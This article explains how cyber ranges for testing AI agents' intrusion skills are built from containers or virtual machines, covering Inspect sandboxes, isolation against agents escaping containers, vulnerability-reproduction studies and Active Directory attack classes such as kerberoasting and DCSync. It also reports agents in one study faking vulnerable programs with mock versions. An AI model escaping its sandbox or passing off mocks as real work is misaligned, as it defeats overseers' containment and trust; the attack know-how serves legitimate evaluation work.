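# Containers and full virtual machines as the basis of test networks for AI intrusion

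## What are containers and virtual machines, and how is a test network built from each?

A cyber range (or range) is a network of computers built to be attacked. Security teams train on ranges, and AI developers and government institutes now use them to measure whether an AI agent (a language model that issues commands, reads the output and decides what to try next) can break into a network and move through it. The hosts in a range are usually containers or virtual machines (VMs), which software creates on a few large servers, rather than physical machines. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, network and users but runs on the server's operating-system kernel. A VM boots a complete operating system, including its own kernel.

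A range's substrate is the technology that runs its hosts. It affects which weaknesses a builder can plant, what an intruder gains by taking over a host, and how many resources each repetition takes. Two agents with the same score on ranges with different substrates may therefore have shown quite different abilities.

### The kernel and its system calls

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, processes, files and devices, which ordinary programs can use only through requests to the kernel, known as system calls. For example, a web server makes one system call to accept a visitor's connection, others to open and read the page on disk, and another to send the page back. At each step, the kernel checks whether the account running the web server has permission. The administrator's account, called root on Linux, passes nearly all of these checks, and an attacker who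 corrupts the kernel can bypass them all.

On Linux, `uname -r` prints the release number of the running kernel. On a test network, it is a quick but rough way to tell whether a host is a container or a virtual machine.

### Containers

NIST (2017), the US standards agency, describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with a way of packaging software. Linux kernel features provide the virtualization. In *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers*, Grattafiori (2016) writes that namespaces separate the containers, control groups limit them, and a reduced set of root powers restricts what they can do.

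A namespace gives a group of processes a private version of something the kernel otherwise keeps for the whole machine, such as the process list, the file tree or the network interfaces. For example, a program that lists all processes from inside a container gets only that container's processes. Docker, the best-known container software, gives each container its own network stack and connects the containers on a server through a virtual bridge, so they behave like physical machines on one Ethernet switch. They can ping one another and open TCP connections, which is enough to build a simple network.

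Control groups cap the memory, processor time and disk traffic that a container can use so that one runaway process does not bring down the whole server, but they do not hide anything from the container.

Docker restricts root in two ways. First, Linux divides the administrator's powers into separate permissions, called capabilities, and Docker grants a container only a few of them. By default, root inside a container cannot mount a file system or load a module, which is a piece of code that extends the running kernel. Second, Docker filters system calls with seccomp. The default profile blocks about 44 of the more than 300 calls that Linux offers, and a program that tries one gets a permission error. Docker blocks some calls because they change things that all containers share, such as the system clock and the keyring in which the kernel holds cryptographic keys. It blocks others, including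 those of io_uring, because of known attacks. io_uring is an interface for fast input and output, and its flaws have let intruders escape from containers.

These restrictions protect the server, but they also mean that an attacker who becomes root in a default container can do less than root on an ordinary machine. The attacker will also usually find fewer services there. According to Docker, a typical server runs a remote-login service, a task scheduler and logging programs with root privileges, whereas the infrastructure around a container usually handles those jobs. A builder who wants an intruder to find a badly configured scheduler therefore has to add one to the container.

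Containers are packaged as images. An image is a stack of read-only layers, each recording the files that one build step added or changed. Every container started from the image gets its own thin writable layer on top, so copies take little extra disk space. In *Sandboxing the Cyberspace for Cybersecurity Education and Learning*, Karagiannis, Magkos and colleagues (2020) ran ten containers of WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable web application, and found that after the first one the others took no further disk space until something changed their files.

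### Virtual machines

A hypervisor is the program that creates virtual machines and divides the physical hardware among them. KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel, is a common one. The hypervisor gives each VM virtual hardware, including processors, memory, a disk and network cards. The operating system installed on the VM, called the guest, starts as it would on a real computer. Firmware finds the boot loader, which loads the guest kernel, which then starts the services.

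System calls inside the VM go to the guest kernel, not the host's kernel. Root in the guest can load modules, set the clock or reboot, and the effects stay within that VM. The hypervisor supplies virtual hardware, so the builder can also install an operating system other than Linux.

A disk image stores the contents of the virtual disk, usually as a single large file that holds everything from the boot loader to the users' documents. A snapshot records the state of that disk at one moment, and can also record the memory. After an agent has wrecked a host, the evaluator restores the snapshot. If the hosts are containers, the evaluator normally deletes them and starts new ones from the same container images.

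Containers often run inside virtual machines. The *Security* page of Catalyst Cloud, a cloud provider, notes that containers typically share the kernel of a host VM, so the kernel release that `uname -r` prints in a container may belong to a virtual machine rather than a physical server. The page also names two hybrids: Kata Containers, which runs a container inside a lightweight VM, and gVisor, which intercepts the container's system calls.

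### One small office network on both substrates

Suppose a company has a web server, a database of customer records and one office workstation, all behind a firewall that lets outsiders reach only the web server. The evaluator's physical server runs Ubuntu 24.04 with Linux kernel 6.8.

For the container version, the builder writes a Dockerfile for each host: a short recipe that names a base image, installs programs and copies in configuration, including whatever weakness the agent is to find. A Compose file then lists the hosts and connects them. Abridged, it could look like this:

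```yaml
services:
  default:                  # the agent's machine
    image: attack-tools
    networks: [outside]
  firewall:
    build: ./firewall
    cap_add: [NET_ADMIN]
    networks: [outside, inside]
  web:
    build: ./web
    networks: [inside]
  database:
    build: ./database
    networks: [inside]
  workstation:
    build: ./workstation
    networks: [inside]
networks:
  outside: {internal: true}
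  inside: {internal: true}
```

The firewall is the only host on both networks, and its rules forward a single port to the web server. It needs an extra capability, `NET_ADMIN`, because Docker does not let an ordinary container change network settings. When the builder starts the range, the kernel that is already running creates new namespaces and starts the listed programs in them, so nothing has to boot. These programs are a web server, a database, a packet filter and, on the workstation, perhaps a script that opens mail as an employee would.

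For the VM version, the builder makes a disk image for each host by installing an operating system, manually or with a script, and then the host's programs. A second description specifies each VM's hardware, for example two processors, 4 GB of memory and one network card, with two cards for the firewall. Virtual switches replace the Compose networks. Every host boots its own kernel at the start of a trial.

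| Host | Container version | Kernel in use | VM version | Kernel in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Debian 12 image | Linux 6.8 | Debian 12 | Linux 6.1 |
| Database | Ubuntu 22.04 image | Linux 6.8 | Ubuntu 22.04 | Linux 5.15 |
| Workstation | Ubuntu 24.04 image with a mail client | Linux 6.8 | Windows 11 | Windows |
| Firewall | Alpine Linux image with packet-filter rules | Linux 6.8 | OPNsense, a ready-made firewall system | FreeBSD |

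In the container version, the web server's files come from Debian 12, which ships with kernel 6.1, but `uname -r` prints 6.8 there and on every other host. The builder cannot give the database an older kernel without giving it to every other host too. The workstation differs most between the two versions. Windows programs need the Windows kernel, which a Linux server does not have, so the container version uses a Linux desktop instead. Karagiannis and colleagues had the same problem and could deploy Windows hosts only with KVM or a similar hypervisor.

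These hosts can be used for two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to recover a hidden string, usually from one host or a few. The evaluator could keep only the agent's machine and the web server, hide the string in a file on the web server, and count the task as solved when the agent reports it. On the full range, the agent has to take over the web server first, then discover that there are other machines behind the firewall and use what it finds (such as a stored database password) to reach them. Karagiannis and colleagues note that complex network layouts are rare in capture-the-flag exercises and more typical of ranges.

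### The agent's machine and its targets

The `default` host in the Compose file is the agent machine, which holds the attack tools and runs the agent's commands. Everything else in the file makes up the target network. The language model runs outside both, usually on its developer's servers.

An evaluator can make the agent's machine a container and the targets VMs. Karagiannis and colleagues mention running Kali Linux, a distribution that comes with attack tools, as a container, and they also ran KVM inside containers, with three VMs in each. The reverse arrangement is just as easy to build. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that puts each coding agent in its own microVM, a VM with its own Linux kernel and most of the emulated hardware left out. The agent can start containers inside it. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, a guide for software developers,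 explains that the agent's Docker commands go to a Docker service that exists only inside that VM and has no access to the containers outside. If an evaluator put the office network in those inner containers, the agent would run in a VM and attack only containers.

This is easy to miss because people use the word "sandbox" for both layers. *Sandboxes*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) documentation for its evaluation software, gives sandboxes two purposes: to confine the code that a model's tools execute, and to supply network hosts for a cybersecurity evaluation.

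### The Inspect sandboxing toolkit

That software is Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models. Inspect and the model stay outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends in the commands that the model requests. In August 2025 the institute published a set of three plugins that create the sandboxes. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute has helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research adopt them. The post recommends each plugin for a different situation.

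Docker Compose, the option to begin with, handles evaluations with several containers and takes files like the one above as input. Inspect creates a separate set of containers for each attempt so that parallel attempts do not interfere with each other, and it removes the containers afterwards.

UK AISI suggests Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over many servers, for more complex environments because it can start and stop containers as demand changes. The institute's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* presents its Kubernetes plugin as a way to run agent evaluations securely at scale, but says other organizations may have to adapt it because the institute designed it around its own infrastructure.

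Proxmox, an open-source platform for managing virtual machines, is recommended for high-risk evaluations because VMs provide stronger isolation. It can be awkward to host. *Proxmox VE*, a page from the vendor decyphertek, says that a rented cloud machine must support nested virtualization (running VMs inside a VM) to host it.

In July 2025 UK AISI's *Inspect Integrations* listed Kubernetes and Proxmox as the only add-on sandboxes. By June 2026 UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* listed six more, several from outside the institute. Two provide virtual machines, one by renting them from Amazon's EC2 cloud service and the other through Vagrant, a tool that drives many different hypervisors. Podman is an alternative to Docker, and the Policy plugin adds finer control over commands and file access. Daytona and Modal run sandboxes in their own clouds. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, the documentation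 for both plugins, states that Daytona accepts Compose files with several services and Modal does not, a difference that matters for ranges. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the institute's current guide to the subject, also lists NVIDIA's OpenShell, which enforces rules on file and network access.

According to the same guide, neither the Proxmox nor the Vagrant plugin accepts Dockerfiles or Compose files. A team that starts with containers and later wants virtual machines must describe its hosts again in another format.

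### Fidelity of the targets and isolation of the agent

Evaluators choose between containers and virtual machines for two separate reasons, fidelity and isolation. A test network has fidelity if its hosts have the same operating systems, services and weaknesses as the networks it represents. Isolation means that the agent cannot get out of the test and do damage elsewhere. UK AISI recommends Proxmox for high-risk work because of isolation, so the recommendation would hold even if every target were a plain Linux web server that a container could reproduce well.

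The toolkit's accompanying protocol divides isolation further into the tools a model may use, the protection of the host system, and the model's access to outside networks. A VM mainly helps protect the host system. Docker acknowledges that a container's default settings may not isolate it completely, especially in combination with a kernel vulnerability. UK AISI advises evaluators not to rely on an unprivileged account inside the container, because a capable model may become root there. In March 2026, UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of containers.

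Network access depends more on configuration than on whether the test network uses containers or virtual machines. If the evaluator supplies no Compose file, Inspect writes one that cuts the sandbox off from every network. A custom file replaces that one entirely, and Compose allows outbound internet traffic by default. In the office example, the two `internal: true` lines keep the agent off the internet. These settings restrict only what runs inside the containers, so they don't affect tools that work from outside the sandbox, such as Inspect's web search.

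A test may need virtual machines for its targets but not to confine the agent, or the reverse. Testing whether a weak agent can attack Windows requires virtual machines as targets, even if the agent poses little danger. A strong agent tested on web-application flaws may need to run inside a virtual machine, although containers work well as its targets. So when evaluators report that they "ran the agent in a virtual machine", they are describing how they confined it, and the hosts it attacked may all have been containers on a single kernel.

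## Which attacks work the same way in a container as in a virtual machine?

Most attacks that reach a Linux host over the network work the same way whether the host is a container or a virtual machine. The attacker exploits a mistake in a program, its configuration or someone's choice of password, and a builder can copy all of these into a container image. The kernel carries data between the attacker and the program without interpreting it. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI agent can break into Linux web servers and reuse the passwords it finds there would pay more for virtual machines and test the same skills.

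### Flaws above the kernel

SQL injection is a typical example. Suppose the office's web server has a page for looking up customers by name, and the page inserts the visitor's text directly into a database query. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` turns a request for one customer into a request for all of them. The kernel passes this text along as it would an ordinary search. The mistake is in the page's code, which is the same in the container on Linux 6.8 and in the VM on Linux 6.1.

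Attacks on network services work the same way in containers and VMs for the same reason. Older versions of Samba, which lets Linux machines share files with Windows ones, could pass usernames to a command shell without filtering them, so an attacker could run a command by putting it in the username. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. A client could send a short message, claim that it was long, and receive the difference from the server's memory, which might contain other users' secrets. Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026) used *NICE*, their framework for rebuilding known vulnerabilities in VMs, to put the vulnerable OpenSSL 1.0.1e on an otherwise recent operating system. The attack still recovered a secret that another client had sent, because the flaw was in the library and did not need a kernel of the same age.

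*Vulnerability Exploitation In Docker Container Environments* (Bettini, 2015) describes a real break-in at a company that ran the search engine Elasticsearch in Docker. The intruder used CVE-2014-3120, a publicly known flaw that lets outsiders run code on the server. Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks, already had a module for this flaw, and the module also works against Elasticsearch in a container.

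Some attacks on memory are a partial exception because the attacker needs to know where a program keeps its data, and a kernel setting controls whether those addresses are randomized. Containers normally inherit the server's setting, so an old exploit that relies on fixed addresses may fail in a container even though the vulnerable program is there.

Stored credentials are easier to reproduce because they are only data. A database password in a settings file or a private key in a home directory works in either a container or a virtual machine, as long as the receiving program accepts it.

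Attacks that exploit weak file permissions also work in containers. The kernel enforces these permissions, but Linux kernels apply the same basic rules to each file's owner, group and permission bits, and container images preserve all three. If any user can edit a backup script that root runs every night, an intruder can add a command for root to run. This works in a container as long as the builder has added a task scheduler. Intruders also commonly exploit programs whose permission bits let them run as root. Docker's optional `no-new-privileges` setting blocks this, so a builder who wants the agent to find such a program must leave it off.

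### Nakata and Otsuka's comparison

Nakata and Otsuka (2020) tested the argument in *Evaluation of Vulnerability Reproducibility in Container-Based Cyber Range*. They wanted to know whether schools and universities could replace expensive VM-based ranges with containers, which used less than a tenth of the resources in their measurements.

Nakata and Otsuka's targets were Metasploitable 2 and Metasploitable 3, two deliberately vulnerable systems for practising attacks. Both come as virtual machines, and no official container images were available. They therefore packed each VM's files into an archive and turned it into a container image with `docker import`. They left out the directories `/boot`, `/dev`, `/mnt`, `/proc`, `/sys` and `/tmp`. `/boot` holds the kernel and the files needed to start it, which a container does not use.

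The researchers ran the VMs in VirtualBox and the containers in Docker on the same laptop, running Ubuntu 18.04. They placed the containers on the laptop's own network segment instead of Docker's standard network, and did not restrict traffic between the containers. They then scanned both versions with four tools and attacked them with Metasploit modules.

Nakata and Otsuka describe the operating system and hardware as an "oracle" that answers a program's system calls. If a program produces the same output with every oracle, an exercise that uses it does not depend on whether it runs in a container, a VM or a physical machine. They assumed that a VM and a physical machine are nearly identical, so they compared containers only with VMs.

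To measure agreement, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of different items in the two sets together:

J(V, C) = |V ∩ C| / |V ∪ C|

V is the set of results from the VM, and C is the set from the container. The index is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no results.

Suppose a scanner finds five flaws on the VM version of the office's web server and five on the container version, and four of them are the same. Together the scans found six distinct flaws, so the index is 4/6, or about 0.67. Two scans can therefore find the same number of flaws without finding the same ones. The index does not count flaws that neither scan can detect.

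OpenVAS, a general vulnerability scanner, produced the most detailed comparison. Nakata and Otsuka grouped its findings by CWE, a standard classification of software weaknesses. The container and virtual machine versions had the same count in every category, including 82 findings of improper input validation, 66 of buffer errors and 7 of SQL injection.

The first scan of the container missed several of the vulnerabilities found in the virtual machine because, without a boot process, nothing had started the services that contained them. Nakata and Otsuka looked up each missing vulnerability, started the service or corrected its settings, and scanned again.

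Nmap, which identifies the services a host offers to the network, also missed some at first, especially those for remote connections. After similar repairs, it found the same 19 groups of services on both versions, including file transfer, remote login and databases. Nikto2, a web-server scanner, gave identical results on both.

The fourth scanner, OWASP ZAP, sends test inputs to web applications and reports suspicious responses. Its results for Metasploitable 2 differed:

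| Type of flaw reported by ZAP | VM | Container | Highest possible Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 358 | 422 | 0.85 |
| Cross-site scripting (reflected) | 1,075 | 1,000 | 0.93 |
| Command injection | 361 | 342 | 0.95 |
| File inclusion | 209 | 206 | 0.99 |
| Path traversal | 21 | 21 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that every alert in the smaller set also appears in the larger one. For SQL injection, that gives 358/422. The true value could be lower, because the published counts do not show which alerts matched.

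Nakata and Otsuka suggest that services, settings or missing files may explain why ZAP found some types of flaw less often in the container. For the types it found more often, such as SQL injection, they say the container's use of the host's resources still has to be checked as a possible cause. They do not report a second ZAP scan of the same VM, which would have shown how much the counts vary by chance. Some of ZAP's tests depend on how long the server takes to answer, so a difference in speed could change the number of alerts even if the application is the same.

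All 21 Metasploit modules that Nakata and Otsuka list worked on both the container and virtual machine versions, with the same output and behaviour. Nine are exploits, including ones for the Samba username flaw and for a backdoor in the chat server UnrealIRCd. The other 12 are auxiliary modules, which mostly gather information or test logins, though one reads a server's memory through Heartbleed.

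### What the 99.3% figure measures

The paper reports an overall similarity of 0.993, and its abstract claims that "99.3% of the vulnerabilities are reproducible". The conclusion gives 0.997 without explaining the difference.

Nakata and Otsuka do not explain how they combined the results. If every alert in their tables counted as one item, the overall index could be at most about 0.95, because ZAP produced most of the alerts and most of the disagreement. Averaging over the rows of the tables, so that each type of flaw or service counts once, gives about 0.99. The published figure is therefore probably closer to an average over categories than to a share of individual vulnerabilities.

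A more serious limitation is that the comparison covered only vulnerabilities that scanners found over the network and Metasploit modules that could attack something the scanners had detected. None of the 21 modules is a local privilege escalation exploit, which an intruder would use to go from an ordinary account to full control of the host. The experiment therefore covered reconnaissance and the first break-in, but little of what an intruder can do afterwards.

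Metasploitable 2 normally boots a Linux kernel from 2008, but its container version lacks the boot files and ran on the laptop's much newer kernel. One module, for the compiler service distcc, gives the attacker an ordinary account on either version. On the VM, the attacker could then try exploits for the old kernel, which is absent from the container. The comparison would still record a perfect match because it ended once the module had worked.

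Nakata and Otsuka say that container-based exercises should exclude kernel vulnerabilities and attacks on the host's configuration. They also exclude resource-exhaustion attacks, after testing them in both VMs and containers. Filling a VM's memory or disk slowed or stopped only that VM, but doing the same in a container with Docker's default settings slowed or stopped the whole laptop. They note that limits on memory and storage may reduce the problem.

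The 99.3% figure therefore measures how closely the results of network scans and remote attacks match on two copies of the same files, after someone has repaired the container copy. This is good evidence that containers can reproduce network-facing flaws on Linux, although it comes from only two systems. It does not mean that a container can reproduce 99.3% of all vulnerabilities.

Nakata and Otsuka could see which services were missing because they had the original VM for comparison. An evaluator who builds a range directly from containers has no such reference and might not realize that an agent failed only because the service it was supposed to attack never started.

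Attacks launched from inside a container succeed less consistently. *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (Lin, Lei and colleagues, 2018) reports that 50 of 88 exploits (56.8%) worked from inside. This does not contradict the 21 successes out of 21, since the two studies chose their attacks differently, but it shows how much the attacker's starting point can matter.

No later study appears to have repeated Nakata and Otsuka's paired comparison. Researchers have instead tried to rebuild large numbers of known vulnerabilities, often in containers.

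### Rebuilding known vulnerabilities at scale

Several projects put vulnerable software into containers before AI agents could do this. Vulhub is a community collection of ready-to-run vulnerable Docker environments. Parssegny, Levillain and colleagues (2023) needed vulnerable containers to test security policies. In *Reproduction automatisée de vulnérabilités logicielles dans un environnement conteneurisé*, they presented DECRET, a tool that rebuilds vulnerable Debian programs in containers. The tool Exploit2Docker generated 484 WordPress environments, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that it did not test whether attacks on them would work.

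In newer systems, language-model agents read a vulnerability's public description, install the affected software and demonstrate an attack. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 554 vulnerabilities published between May and December 2025. Their agents reported 499 successes, but 187 failed a manual check, leaving 312, or 56% of the total. The paper's headline figure of 66.2% excludes cases that the researchers considered impossible to reproduce, such as those whose source code is no longer available.

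The most common reason for failing the check was that the agents had written a mock version of the vulnerable program instead of installing the real one. This happened in 94 cases, and in 42 of them the real program was unavailable because its owners had deleted it or charged for it. However, Luo and colleagues attribute the lowest success rate of any language, 46.1% for vulnerabilities in shell scripts, to interactions with the operating system that are difficult to reproduce in a container.

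He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, also used Docker and reproduced 112 of 200 vulnerabilities, with success rates of 59.2% for web vulnerabilities and 44.2% for the rest. Of the 88 failures, 52 occurred while the agents were building the environment, before they had attacked anything. According to He and colleagues, the main difficulty with non-web vulnerabilities is building the right version of a program with the right dependencies. A VM would not remove that difficulty, because someone would still have to find and install the same versions.

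Two comparable projects used virtual machines (VMs). *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) saved each successful environment as a VM snapshot. Nguyen and colleagues used full VMs running NixOS, a Linux distribution whose entire configuration fits in a text file.

| Study | Form of the vulnerable environment | Vulnerabilities tried | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
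| Luo and colleagues | Docker containers | 554 | 312 (56%) |
| He and colleagues | Docker containers | 200 | 112 (56%) |
| Ullah and colleagues | Saved as VM snapshots | 841 | 428 (51%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | NixOS virtual machines | 110 | 60 (55%) |

The rates are close, but the projects used different vulnerabilities, models and budgets, so the table cannot show that the choice between containers and VMs makes no difference. It does show that a failure rate of nearly half is not unique to containers. Many of the failures in the VM projects came from limits on the agents' time or spending. Ullah and colleagues stopped work on a vulnerability after $5 or 45 minutes, and 198 of their failures came from exceeding one of these limits. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes, and 34 of their 110 attempts ran out of time.

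He and colleagues' 200 cases included 79 that Ullah and colleagues' system had failed to reproduce, and He's team reproduced 34 of these in Docker. Those 34 vulnerabilities did not need a full virtual machine, so the earlier system had failed on them for some other reason, perhaps its weaker models or smaller budget.

Ranges need several hosts that work together, and there is less evidence about such setups. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) needed more than one container for 20 of the 71 vulnerabilities they reproduced. One of these, a flaw in a client program, needed a second container to act as the web server the program connected to. Luo and colleagues found that agents succeeded slightly more often with two containers than with one, because most two-container environments were a standard web application and its database. With three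 or four containers, the success rate fell 10% below that of single containers, as the agents struggled to connect the services and start them in the right order. Even these environments are small compared with a corporate network.

Container environments can also stop working as they age, because their recipes often download base images and packages that may disappear from the internet. When Nguyen and colleagues tried vultest, an older tool for building vulnerable environments, they could not reproduce most of its vulnerabilities because its base images were no longer accessible. DECRET avoids part of this problem by taking old package versions from Debian's historical archive. An evaluator who wants to compare agents over several years should keep the finished images as well as the recipes.

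The success rates do not measure the share of all known vulnerabilities that would work in a container, because the researchers selected their cases beforehand. Luo and colleagues used a language model to remove vulnerabilities incompatible with Linux containers, and gave lower priority to those that needed special hardware or proprietary software. Even the 110 cases that Nguyen and colleagues tried in VMs included no kernel or system vulnerabilities. Their separate archive, which people helped to build, is more varied. Of its 56 vulnerabilities, 49 are in applications without a graphical interface, 3 in system software, 1 in a graphical application and 3 in the kernel. Nguyen and colleagues say container-based tools cannot reproduce the kernel flaws. Because they chose the collection for variety, three in 56 is not an estimate of how common such flaws are.

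## Why do container networks leave out Windows and Active Directory?

Linux containers cannot run Windows. Most corporate networks depend on Active Directory (AD), Microsoft's system for managing accounts, computers and permissions, and its central servers run Windows. A test network made of Linux containers therefore usually has no AD. Microsoft offers Windows containers, but they cannot join an AD domain, and Microsoft does not support running a domain's central server in one. An evaluator testing whether an agent can take over a typical office network generally needs virtual machines.

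### How a Windows domain works

A domain is a group of users and computers that share one AD database. Domain controllers are the Windows servers that store this database and check logins. According to Shyne and Prager (2023), who write for the security company SpecterOps, the database holds the domain's users, groups, permission settings and password hashes. A hash is a value computed from a password, which lets a server check the password without storing it. An intruder who copies the database can try to recover the passwords and use many of the hashes directly.

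Suppose the small office from the earlier example hires more staff. Its administrator adds a domain controller and a file server, and joins the Windows 11 workstation to the domain. An employee called Ana can now log in at any workstation with the same password. When she logs in and opens a folder on the file server, the computers use Kerberos, AD's main login protocol:

1. Ana's workstation encrypts the current time with a key derived from her password and sends the result to the domain controller. The controller has the same key, so it can check the message. It replies with a ticket that proves Ana has logged in.
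2. The workstation sends this ticket back and asks for access to the file server. The controller issues a service ticket, encrypted with a key that belongs to the file server's account.
3. The file server decrypts the service ticket, reads Ana's identity and groups from it, and decides whether she may open the folder.

Windows keeps tickets and some hashes in memory so that users do not have to keep retyping their passwords. If an administrator logs in at the same workstation to fix a problem, Windows may keep the administrator's credentials there too. Many networks still accept NTLM, an older protocol in which a stolen hash works as well as the password. An intruder who controls one workstation may therefore be able to take control of many others.

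Larger companies often have several domains, grouped into one or more forests. A trust lets users from one domain use resources in another. *Thomas the hack engine at Max speed on the IPT tracks*, Bureau Veritas' write-up of a hacking workshop, explains that trusts run in both directions by default and can extend to further domains. Many companies also run AD Certificate Services, which issues digital certificates that users and computers can present instead of a password.

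### What attacks on Active Directory test

Some attacks, such as password spraying, need only a domain controller that responds over the network. The intruder tries only a few likely passwords on each of many accounts, because domains commonly lock an account after several wrong guesses. Happe and Cito (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* that "winter2022" may succeed while the same word with an exclamation mark fails and brings the account closer to being locked.

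Kerberoasting exploits the second step of the login. Any domain user can request a service ticket. If the service's account has a weak password, the intruder can guess it offline, where no lockout applies. AS-REP roasting is a similar attack on accounts for which an administrator has turned off the check in the first step. Both attacks test whether an agent can recognize vulnerable accounts and pass data correctly from one tool to the next.

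Stealing credentials from memory requires a Windows host that the agent already controls. The technique tests whether the agent can work out which machines powerful accounts have used, get administrative control of one, and use the credentials it finds there to reach other machines.

Attacks on directory permissions mainly test an agent's planning. For example, Ana's account might be able to reset a colleague's password, the colleague might be able to add members to a group, and that group might administer the file server. No single permission looks dangerous, but together they let an attacker who controls Ana's ordinary account take over the server. Certificate services can provide a shortcut if a badly configured template lets ordinary users request certificates in an administrator's name. Attacks on trusts test whether an agent can use its control of one domain to enter another.

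An intruder who has taken over a domain can make eviction very difficult. *Domain of Thrones* (Shyne and Prager, 2023) lists six techniques for keeping access. The intruder can steal credentials on a domain controller, copy its database, or imitate another domain controller and ask for the password data (DCSync). The other three techniques use forged Kerberos tickets (golden tickets), altered ones (diamond tickets) and certificate services.

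### The limits of Windows containers

Microsoft's documentation describes two ways to run a Windows container. Under process isolation, the container shares its host's Windows kernel, while Hyper-V isolation runs each container in a small virtual machine with its own Windows kernel. Both require a Windows host, so an evaluator with a Linux server has to create a Windows VM before running any Windows containers.

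Process isolation also restricts the mix of Windows versions, because a container's version generally has to match its host's. Containers that share one kernel therefore cannot reproduce a company network that runs both Windows Server 2016 and Windows Server 2019.

A Windows container also cannot join a domain. It can instead use a group managed service account, a domain account whose password AD generates and changes automatically. The administrator gives the container a file that names the account, and Windows on the host obtains the credentials. A program in the container can then use the account to log in to a database or file server elsewhere in the domain.

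In the office range, this would allow one realistic scenario, in which the agent breaks into a web application in a Windows container and uses the application's domain account to reach other servers. But employees and administrators do not log in to the container as they would to a domain workstation, so the container does not hold their credentials.

The range would still need a domain controller to check the account. Microsoft does not support domain controllers in containers, so the controller has to be a VM, even if that VM runs inside a container.

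### Substitutes that run on Linux

Samba, the file-sharing software, can also act as an Active Directory domain controller. It provides a directory, Kerberos logins and replication between controllers. It runs on Linux, so a builder can put it in a container. However, Samba stores Windows-style file permissions in attributes that only a process with very broad administrative powers can write, and Docker withholds those powers by default. Builders often grant them to the container, which weakens its isolation.

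Windows and Linux machines can both join a Samba domain, but in an all-container range the members would all be Linux. The agent could still find a Kerberos ticket on one host and use it on another. It could not read the memory of a Windows login process or exploit flaws in Windows' own code, such as PrintNightmare in the print service. Samba also has no equivalent of AD Certificate Services.

A simpler substitute is a script that imitates one Windows service. It might offer a shared folder containing a password or return a prepared Kerberos reply for the agent to crack. Such a script can test a single skill, but it can respond only to actions its author anticipated.

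| Attack class | Windows VMs | Samba controller with Linux members | Scripted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password spraying | Yes | Yes | If the script checks passwords and counts failures |
| Kerberoasting and AS-REP roasting | Yes | Yes | With prepared replies |
| Abuse of directory permissions | Yes | Largely | No |
| DCSync | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theft of credentials from Windows memory | Yes | No | No |
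| Abuse of AD Certificate Services | Yes | No | No |
| Attacks across trusts | Yes | Partly, as Samba's support for trusts is incomplete | No |
| Flaws in Windows code | Yes | No | No |

The table is based on the protocols and programs in each version, not on a paired experiment. Nakata and Otsuka's comparison of VMs and containers included Samba as a file server, but not as a domain controller.

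Happe and Cito argue against synthetic test environments in general. Real exploits sometimes fail or crash the target, which also prevents later attacks, and some attacks depend on waiting for a user to do something. Real Windows servers behave this way without scripting, whereas the designer of a synthetic environment would have to anticipate and script each lockout, crash and waiting time.

A simulation can also represent the network as a graph, without any hosts. BloodHound, a tool widely used by security testers, stores data on the users, computers and permissions of real domains in a graph database and searches for paths to an administrator's account. *Thinking in Graphs* (Dos Santos, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents with ChainGraph, which gives an agent a graph database as external memory.

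The demonstration used an invented intrusion into an AD network. The graph contained weaknesses, attack steps and credentials, with links showing what each step required and produced. A shortest-path query returned an eight-step route from having no login to controlling the forest. Giving the model only this route, instead of the whole record of the intrusion, cut its input text by roughly 98%. Dos Santos describes this figure as an illustrative measurement from a single run.

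ChainGraph is meant to refute the belief that AI agents cannot chain attacks together, but its demonstration does not settle the question because the graph already contained every link in the chain. The paper does not cover how reliably a model could build such a graph from the output of its tools. A graph can test whether an agent chooses a good route, but it treats every attack class in the table as a step that succeeds by definition.

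### Game of Active Directory

The best-known open test network for AD is Game of Active Directory (GOAD), maintained by the security company Orange Cyberdefense. It consists of five Windows VMs in two forests and three domains, all named after places in *Game of Thrones*:

| Domain | Domain controller | Other server |
|---|---|---|
| sevenkingdoms.local | kingslanding, Windows Server 2019 | None |
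| north.sevenkingdoms.local | winterfell, Windows Server 2019 | castelblack, Windows Server 2019 |
| essos.local | meereen, Windows Server 2016 | braavos, Windows Server 2016 |

The first two domains form one forest, and the third forms its own. The servers run Microsoft's web server and database software, and scripts imitate user activity on the network. Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, is on by default on every machine except castelblack.

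Orange Cyberdefense says the lab needs at least 24 GB of memory and about 115 GB of disk space. The finished lab takes up 77 GB of that space, and the original Windows images take up most of the rest. GOAD-Light, which has three VMs, needs 20 GB of memory. The requirements don't list a build time, which depends on the download speed and the server. Installation software creates the VMs from the Windows images, then sets up the domains and adds the deliberate weaknesses.

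The evaluator does not have to repeat the deployment for every trial. Ludus is a tool that deploys ranges on Proxmox, and its guide *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)* covers what the GOAD project describes as a lab "with a maximum of vulns". The guide instructs users to take a snapshot of all the machines as soon as the main lab is deployed. The Windows licences are free trials that expire after 180 days, so a long-running project needs to buy licences or rebuild.

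GOAD's many weaknesses make it efficient for practice, but an agent that misses one way in has many others, which a real company's network might not have. According to Happe and Cito, GOAD's maintainers keep adding vulnerabilities, so the published diagrams of attack routes are incomplete and cannot serve as a fixed baseline. Researchers who want to compare agents over time therefore have to keep using the same version.

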